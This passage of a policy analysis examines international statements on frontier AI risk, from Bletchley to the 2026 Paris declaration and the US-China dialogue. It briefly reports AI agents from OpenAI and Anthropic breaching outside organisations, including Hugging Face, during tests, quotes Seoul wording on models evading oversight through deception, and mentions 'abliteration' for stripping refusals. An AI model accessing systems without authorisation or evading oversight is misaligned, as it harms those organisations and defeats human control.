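ControlAI names the IMF as a possible place for a joint statement on superintelligence. Nearly every country is a member, and the United States and China both sit on its steering committee. But finance ministers think about growth, jobs and debt, and the Fund's staff write about AI in those terms. Gita Gopinath, then the Fund's deputy head, said in May 2024 that most warnings about AI concerned security, privacy, misinformation and ethics, and she wanted to add one about recessions (Eurasia Review's *Crisis Amplifier*). She argued that in a downturn companies would replace workers faster, the unemployed would fail to repay their debts, and automated trading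 could worsen the panic.

IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva spoke about AI repeatedly around the Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. In a speech on 7 October, she warned that share prices depended on AI companies' future earnings and that a disappointment could turn into "a far-reaching shock" (Boston 25 News, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). On 12 October, she compared AI's effect on work to a "slow-moving tsunami". IMF research suggests that AI will improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide and up to 60% in advanced economies (Daily Sabah, *AI 'slow-moving tsunami' but holds global growth, IMF chief says*).

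Four days later Georgieva came closer to the campaigners' subject when she likened AI to a Formula 1 race and asked how to build barriers so that "if a car was to fly out it doesn’t kill people". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the same panel that he thought it was worse, more like racing at night in cars that might have no brakes (Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026)). Georgieva didn't say what a crash would be in AI's case, and most of what she said next was about jobs. At her closing press briefing on 17 October she listed AI as a source of both optimism and worry, alongside inflation, debt, wars and climate (The Straits Times' *IMF chief has ‘optimism’ and ‘worry’ after Bangkok annual meetings* (2026)). She doesn't speak for any government, so her remarks are evidence of the Fund's views but not of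 what its member governments would sign.

In Bangkok the same week, the Americans wanted the IMF steering committee's new statement to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The members compromised on "advanced intelligence technologies", and the statement doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". It says the technologies' uncertain impact, together with rising bond yields, "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities". The committee's chair said that all members had agreed to the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. A year earlier, the chair had called for closer monitoring of systemic risks from AI, investment funds and digital assets, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *IMF steering committee warns of trade tensions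 and AI risks*.

This argument about a name could cause trouble for ControlAI's proposal. If the Americans had won, finance ministers from around the world would have declared that super intelligence posed a risk. Campaigners could have celebrated this as the first such acknowledgement, even though the ministers would have meant the risk from investors' heavy borrowing to build data centres. A leader who wants to warn about AI that far exceeds humans now has to define "super intelligence" every time. The compromise, "advanced intelligence technologies", isn't much better, because it has no settled meaning and each government can interpret it as it likes.

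### Has the language grown stronger or weaker?

The table gives the strongest phrase about risk in the main texts.

| Date | Text and supporters | Strongest risk phrase | Loss of control or extinction? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | G20 leaders, New Delhi | "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI" | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Oct 2023 | G7 leaders, Hiroshima code | "risks from models of making copies of themselves" | Control, indirectly | Yes | Not a member |
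| Nov 2023 | Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | "Issues of control" | Yes | Yes |
| March 2024 | General Assembly, by consensus | "pose risks that could hinder progress" | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers, 27 countries and the EU | "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception" | Control, in substance | Yes | No |
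| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact, by consensus | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2025 | Paris, about 60 countries and organisations | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | Neither | No | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi, 88 countries and organisations | "the potential security aspects" | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| June 2026 | G7 leaders, Evian | "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence" | Neither | Yes | Not a member |
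| Sept 2026 | G20 ministers, Chapel Hill | None of its six themes is safety | Not a theme | Yes | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | IMFC chair, agreed by all members | "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities" | Neither | Yes | Yes |

The four AI summits are the easiest to compare because they form a single series. Their language grew more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, then became much weaker. The G7's language also weakened, from mentioning self-replicating models in 2023 to asking finance ministers to discuss potential risks. The G20 and the IMFC never used strong language. At the UN, the Compact's sentence was stronger than the March resolution's, but nothing since has built on it.

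The decline probably reflects changes in government rather than lower risk, since AI systems became far more capable over the same three years. By the time the G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations. The Biden administration supported the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the Trump administration opposes most international oversight of AI. The hosts' aims mattered too. Sunak wanted a summit about safety, whereas Macron and Modi also wanted investment and a larger role for countries without leading AI companies. Hosts seeking investment have little reason to open with a warning of catastrophe, and the New Delhi summit attracted more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure spending, according to Business Standard.

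The growing number of signatories may also have diluted the texts, but it can't be the only reason. Twenty-eight countries supported the Bletchley text and New Delhi's had 88 endorsements, while Evian's was as bland as any with only seven members and three partners.

Governments therefore share a baseline, but it is old and minimal. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments both accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm by accident, and each knows that the other accepted it. Neither has formally withdrawn its support, but governments have not repeated the sentence since, despite several opportunities. Other governments notice this, as they noticed when the G20 dropped its pledge against protectionism in 2018. In terms of common p-belief, each government may now be less confident than in 2023 that the others take the danger seriously, and may suspect that the others'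 confidence has fallen too.

Leaders could misjudge one another's concern from these texts, because under consensus rules a few reluctant members can weaken a text that the others wanted to be stronger. Remarks by Macron and Virkkunen show that some of those who accepted weak texts wanted stronger ones. This may be why some leaders turned, in September and November 2026, to open statements that only willing governments sign. The second, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process, the commitments companies made at Seoul and the Evian meeting among its groundwork, but not the Bletchley Declaration.

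That omission seems a missed opportunity. A sherpa who proposes a new sentence about catastrophe has to persuade every government to accept it. If she proposes the Bletchley sentence word for word, the US and China would have to fall in line or reject a sentence they have already accepted, in front of the other governments. Britain and France faced similar pressure before they affirmed the sentence on nuclear war in 2022. The Bletchley sentence would give campaigners less than they want, since it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence.

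## What did the leaders' statements of autumn 2026 commit anyone to?

In September 2026, a group of leaders headed by those of Finland and Norway asked companies, governments and the United Nations to act, but made no specific promises themselves. In November, a smaller group in Paris made several promises together with AI companies. These promises had no deadlines, and some were weaker versions of what the first group had requested. Neither group called the danger catastrophic or mentioned extinction.

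### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They and twenty co-signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got round safeguards during tests, exploited security flaws and entered real systems without permission. They named no company, but two incidents fit the description. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

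These incidents gave the leaders a better starting point than governments had at Bletchley in 2023, when they could do little more than predict harm. A break-in that the company responsible has admitted is harder to dispute than a forecast about superintelligence. David Lewis thought common knowledge arises from publicly observable events of this kind. But a break-in is far less serious than extinction, so a government can accept everything the leaders wrote about these incidents and still expect ordinary cybersecurity to solve the problem.

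The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the model's risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

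Only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, but the leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies and didn't say that any of them would pass a law. They addressed the other two requests to governments, including their own, but set no date or first step. The International Court of Justice ruled that Chile's stated willingness to discuss Bolivia's access to the sea did not oblige it to negotiate. Judging by that ruling, a call to explore a new institution creates no legal obligation either.

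The third request is still the most ambitious, because it revives the idea of agreed risk thresholds, which had disappeared from the summit texts after Seoul. If an international body set thresholds in advance, governments would at least know where the others thought the danger began, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not. But crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, and the signatories didn't suggest that companies should stop while governments met.

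### Who signed in September

The first 22 signatories include 18 leaders from 17 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries, which is weaker evidence of what those countries' leaders think. The remaining signatory is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The Commission supervises frontier models under the EU's AI Act, so she has more direct power over American companies than most of the other signatories.

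Ten of the 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, had not supported the Bletchley Declaration in their own name, so the call added new governments to those publicly worried about frontier AI. The call's phrase "serious risks" was weaker than the "catastrophic" harm the other ten had acknowledged three years earlier.

The list stayed open to other leaders, so any count of signatories needs a date. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission. That figure probably counts Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. Seven weeks later, the Élysée published a declaration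 that said the September call had helped lay the groundwork for cooperation, so France endorsed the call at least indirectly.

Few of the countries on the first list have a company that builds frontier AI. They give up little by asking American companies to accept outside testing, which might even help their own firms catch up. This makes their statement less convincing to Washington or Beijing than a similar one from a country with more to lose. It could still be useful among middle powers, because each can now see that the others want international oversight and might join in demanding it.

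Several signatories also sent a conflicting signal that month. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU belong to the G20, whose members reportedly all endorsed the Carolina Principles and their advice against new AI regulators. A government can reject a new national regulator and support an international institution without contradicting itself, but an AI company that read both texts would have trouble telling how much regulation these governments wanted.

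### Company heads before the Security Council

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, which France chaired that month. The Associated Press reported that heads of AI firms told the council the technology could be a risk to everyone. According to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, all fifteen members heard the company heads, and France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of unanticipated capabilities in the most advanced models.

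The briefing was closer to the staff meeting in the office example than either written statement was. American and Chinese representatives heard the same warning at the same meeting, and each knew that the other had heard it. But, like an open letter by experts, the briefing made only the speakers' opinion common knowledge. The Security Council met only for a briefing. Unlike the General Assembly, it can order states to act, but any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

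### Who signed in Paris

President Macron convened about fifty people on 9 November, at the Élysée and by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relied on the French presidency's communiqué, the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD and the heads of seven AI companies.

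The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI signed alongside the company its agents had broken into in July. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

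Macron nevertheless announced that the participants shared an understanding of the situation and that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). His claim is hard to accept because Bessent took part and the United States did not sign. Germany did not sign either, but that is weaker evidence against his claim because its chancellor did not take part.

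There is also some doubt about who signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of states and leaves out Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, so the three states may have joined overnight. But the nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders took part, so an official may have copied the list of participants by mistake.

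Accounts of what the leaders said afterwards fit the shorter list better. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the declaration, while Downing Street confirmed that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had taken part in the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first governments to endorse the text.

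The confusion over who made the joint statement matters because the statement can only create common knowledge if governments know whose it is. The official copies also differ on what the participants said. In the French and Dutch versions, they agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification". Rivals who consider holding back need verification more than anything else listed, and it is unclear from the published texts whether the signatories agreed that it was urgent.

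### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris signatories took up most of the September requests, but usually in softer terms.

| The September request | The Paris response |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation with sufficient access | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards |
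| Shared reporting of serious incidents | A general commitment to reporting and early warning; signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way |
| Access to expertise and evaluation in every region | Non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and a public repository |
| Exploring an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Signatories recognise the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

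The public repository could become the most useful of these, because any government could read the same test results and know that its rivals could read them too. The signatories also want an existing international network of government testing bodies to help make results comparable. The United States helped found that network in 2024, so it could contribute without signing anything. But the signatories decide which findings are sensitive, and they may withhold the ones that would most alarm other governments.

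They set no capability thresholds. They praised the commitments companies made at Seoul but didn't repeat the promise to hold back a model that is too risky. A company that had signed only the Paris text could discover that a model was extremely dangerous, disclose this as promised and go ahead with the model.

Developers promised to install fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This matters because a promise that covered only released products would let a company build a dangerous system and run it privately. But the signatories did not specify when a company must use these mechanisms. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the firms had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, which is more than they agreed to.

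A developer's switch also doesn't work on copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Developers only acknowledged the risk that users might remove such a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", altering the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They added that any response should preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation.

Some of the other promises require little new behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports on the capabilities and risks of their new models. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with evaluators could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. If the signatories keep these promises, that will be poor evidence that the declaration influenced them.

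The toughest-sounding promise is to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But those authorities must first establish or recognise the standards, so in a country that has none for frontier AI, a company can comply by doing nothing. The promise would become demanding if the six governments adopted strict rules, but they didn't say they would.

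Governments promised to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the only one of their own promises that an outsider could easily check. The channels could help with verification, because a company's staff may learn of a dangerous project long before a foreign government does. On liability, governments only recognised the need for laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and cited legal certainty for AI companies as one reason.

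The declaration is a political commitment, and most of it is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A critic could check in a year whether the repository exists and whether each government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. For almost everything else, a signatory could claim that work was in progress.

### Comparison with ControlAI's proposal

ControlAI wanted leaders to treat superintelligence as a threat of catastrophe and extinction. The September signatories wrote of "serious risks to safety and security". Their strongest warning, which they attributed to "leading scientists and executives", was that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage it. The Paris signatories mentioned "large-scale damages", "systemic risks" and "serious harm". Neither group used the word "superintelligence".

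The Paris signatories described the source of the danger more plainly than the signatories at Bletchley or Seoul had. They listed risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" among those their common framework should cover. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The Paris wording gives a government reading it less reason to wonder whether the signatories had only disinformation in mind.

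The companies' signatures make this more convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in reassuring customers, investors and regulators, yet they signed a text that treats loss of control as a risk to test for. Governments could reasonably give that admission extra weight, as courts do with statements against the speaker's own interest. But the American government didn't make the admission, and China can't treat a promise by OpenAI as one by the United States.

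Both groups agreed with ControlAI that the danger needs an international response. In Paris they called the risks "inherently global" and said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. They also went beyond ControlAI's proposal by listing what governments and companies should do next.

But neither group was clear about how severe the danger is, so the statements reveal little about how much the signatories would sacrifice to avoid it. In the worked example, a government with D = 0.5 races even if its rival is certain to hold back. Such a government could honestly have signed either statement, because it also wants tested models and prompt warnings of cyberattacks. Its rivals therefore can't tell from its signature whether it fears extinction.

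### Criticism and follow-up

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's content and that "this is what we need". But he expected it to fail unless regulators followed up, because voluntary standards had not worked before. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews.

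The Paris Call partly meets the Future of Life Institute's September request for practical solutions, because five of the September signatories returned seven weeks later with more detailed commitments and persuaded companies to join them. The critics are right that nobody has to enforce those commitments, but it would be unfair to judge the signatories' compliance from reactions in the first few days.

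France itself was far from the practices it recommended. In mid-October, Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI, which his office ranked alongside space and nuclear matters as a strategic field. Yet a French cybersecurity bill that would make about 15,000 organisations report incidents within 24 hours was almost two years overdue under EU law. Clubic reported that the leaders of the National Assembly took it off the agenda again the day before a debate scheduled for 7 October. A parliamentary committee had extended the bill to software publishers, so it might also have covered some AI developers. A month later, Macron hosted a declaration in favour of incident reporting and early warning.

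Canada's government also has mixed interests. Shortly before the meeting, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. If Canadian authorities ever set the rigorous standards the declaration mentions, they will have to enforce them against a company their government has invested in. Martin-Bariteau says Carney "doesn't seem to like actual regulators".

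Britain has the most ambitious plan. In the week of the September call, Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Stanciuc. At the November meeting, he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions. His office also emphasised AI's potential for treating cancer and dementia. Libnanews describes his aim as international standards. His government is unlikely to propose an international ban on superintelligence, since it has refused to back one at home.

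The G20 would bring the United States and China into the negotiation, but either could weaken the text. Burnham will also have to start from the Carolina Principles if the leaders adopt them in December 2026. If Britain stayed off the Paris list, it may have done so to look neutral to the Americans. If the Dutch list is correct, Burnham has already endorsed wording on loss of control that he could propose to the rest of the G20.

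## What have the United States and China acknowledged to each other?

In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments reported, in matching words, that their presidents wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the one specific limit on AI that presidents of both countries have put on record. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump's Treasury secretary has since claimed that the two countries have a wider understanding about military AI, but Beijing has not confirmed this. The two countries' presidents have never jointly said that AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

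The United States and China matter most because each sees the other as its main rival. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump ranked the United States first in AI and China second, and suggested that no other country was close. An American official who proposes restraining OpenAI will have to explain what happens if Chinese companies continue their work, and assurances from Finland or Canada cannot answer that question.

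After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. If the same sentence appears in both readouts, it works almost like a joint statement, because each government has publicly accepted the words and can see that the other has too. A sentence in only one readout may be what that side hoped to hear. A remark in a television interview is weaker still, since officials can later say the speaker was summarising loosely.

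### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's readout included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022. China's agreement was an achievement because it had not made that promise before and had suspended nuclear arms talks with Washington in July 2024, in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

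Both governments published the principle in matching terms, so each president could be confident that the other had accepted it. But presumably neither country planned to let a computer launch its missiles, so the promise was easy to make and revealed little about how much either feared AI.

The promise also covers only the final decision. A president might order a strike because an AI system's analysis of satellite data indicated that missiles would land in ten minutes. A human would have made that decision, even though he had no time to check the analysis. The two governments did not say how far they would allow AI to inform such decisions, or how either could check what the other was doing.

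Biden left office nine weeks later. Neither side seems to have renounced the understanding, but neither has published any rules for carrying it out. Trump and Xi could have repeated it on 19 November 2026, when they issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also covered UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court, but not AI, so Chinese officials cannot tell from the declaration whether Trump accepts what Biden accepted. One possible reason for the omission is that Putin, who had no part in the 2024 understanding, did not want to join it.

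### One dialogue with two names

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, prepared the next step. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), Bessent told reporters on 21 September 2026 that the two countries were setting up "the U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats".

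Three days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi then said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". He did not propose a specific limit, so Trump may have been right that China wanted no new rules yet. But Xi stressed a danger that Trump's post left out, which illustrates why one leader's description of another's position is poor evidence of it, even on the day they meet.

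Xi made the statement during a state visit hosted by Trump, with reporters from around the world listening, so everyone could see that Trump knew of it. Trump mentioned AI only in passing in his own remarks.

The two governments then published the results separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology.

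| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

Officials probably negotiated a single text, and each government then inserted its own term. Apart from that term, the text is as well confirmed as the nuclear understanding. Each government can be sure that the other agreed to talk and to set up a channel. But they acknowledged very little about the danger itself, since even an AI enthusiast would accept that AI has both risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and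 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications could matter if an AI system caused an accident between their armed forces.

### What the incident channel still lacks

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but governments can differ widely on what that includes.

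VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, describes what experts think the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a government to send a warning when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need technical staff for the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

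Without an agreed threshold for reporting incidents, neither government can learn much from the other's silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials see a 30% chance that a Chinese AI system will cause a serious incident in a given year. If they think Beijing would report 95% of such incidents, a year without a report lowers their estimate of the chance that one occurred to about 2%. If they think Beijing would report only half, it lowers their estimate to about 18%.

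Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A report might embarrass a national champion or reveal how capable its newest model is, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, players fail to coordinate because messages can get lost by accident, but officials using this channel would have to worry more about reports that the other side withholds.

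Bessent wanted more than a hotline, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test new models before companies release them and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command" (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). If American and Chinese testers used similar methods and shared some results, each government could judge the other's concern by what the other's testers looked for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

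### A shared word with two meanings

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The State Council, however, continued to call the technology AI.

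China's agreement would not have settled much anyway, because researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human abilities, while American officials now use it for AI in general. One VOA report mixes the two meanings. It calls ordinary military AI "SI", but in the same report an American member of Congress calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts that people could control a system a thousand times smarter than they are. The report also quotes President Trump calling superintelligence "almost completely good". A reader who knows only the researchers' definition would think Trump was praising the kind of system that Wang doubts people could control.

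A Chinese translator has to choose between these meanings. The usual Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, conveys what the American officials mean by "super intelligence". The literal translation, *chaoji zhineng*, suggests a far more powerful technology. If both presidents signed the sentence "super intelligence must remain under human control", Trump could mean that military drones need operators, and Xi could mean that nobody should build a system too capable to control. Both could sign sincerely and still not know whether the other feared losing control of AI.

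Ordinary words cause the same difficulty. In Shenzhen, Xi urged both countries to guard against risks from AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates these as "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) has "security risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so an American could hear a warning about AI systems that go wrong or about enemies who misuse them.

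### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, a few hours before their meeting with Putin. According to Xinhua's account, which Global Times repeats, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Washington.

The next day Bessent made a more specific claim on CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent had sat beside Trump as the talks began, so he was well placed to know what the two men said.

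But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement but had received no answer when it published.

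Bessent's own versions also differ. In the first, a human must take part in any military decision. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an operation in which an AI system chose targets for a hundred drones, it would comply with the second version, because a person launched it, but break the first. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it.

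Bessent was reporting a promise by Xi, and only China can confirm that Xi made it. International law doesn't change this. The International Court of Justice accepts that ministers can sometimes bind a state on matters within their field, but a Treasury secretary has no authority over weapons. A private, spoken promise can be binding, as Norway's was over Greenland, but the court in that case knew what the Norwegian foreign minister had said because he had written down his own reply.

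If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi have common knowledge of the principle because they told each other face to face, but their armed forces do not. Commanders looking for their own country's position will find a general sentence about human control on the Chinese side and a television interview on the American side. Neither side's commanders can infer the other's orders, although in a crisis they may have only minutes to decide whether a drone attack was deliberate. The 2024 understanding at least gave both sides a published sentence to consult.

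Bessent's account may differ from China's because Xi spoke only of human control in general and the Americans took this to include weapons. Or Xi may have agreed to the military rule but preferred not to publish it. Neither government has released anything that shows which explanation is correct.

China has a motive for keeping such a promise vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to approve each step would remove some of that advantage. The United States has a similar motive. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the American armed forces, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

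### What Trump has said in public

Before the September summit, Trump had dismissed warnings that AI poses catastrophic risks as a "hoax" (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen eight weeks later, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything that would stifle it. But he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

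Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November, he announced at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, but notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply them.

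These remarks are consistent if Trump objects mainly to rules set by other countries or international bodies, and not to a deal with Xi. In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. If this is Trump's view, ControlAI's plan to work through the G20 and the UN would be harder to carry out, but a bilateral agreement would still be possible.

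Beijing has less reason to believe that Trump would accept burdensome limits. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins". As in the worked example, a leader who sees a larger prize in racing alone must fear catastrophe far more before he holds back. On this evidence, Trump now admits that AI carries some danger, but he has not said that the danger outweighs the prize.

His chief negotiator, Bessent, has also given a misleading account of where the danger comes from. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that American laboratories have to stay ahead to defend the country. But OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed attacks by their own models, and VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If Bessent repeats his claim in the dialogue, Chinese officials may suspect that the incident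 channel is for complaints about them.

### What China has said and done

Xi has been more consistent than Trump. He called publicly for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, so American officials can be fairly sure that this is China's official position. His statements are less clear evidence that he fears AI, because China is behind and would gain from limits that slow the leading country.

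Xi also told Trump in September that competition should stay within bounds and be "a race of catching up with one another", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. American officials say China is catching up unfairly. Kratsios wrote in a memo that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation comes from a rival and concerns theft rather than safety, but a government that believes it will doubt that China intends to slow down.

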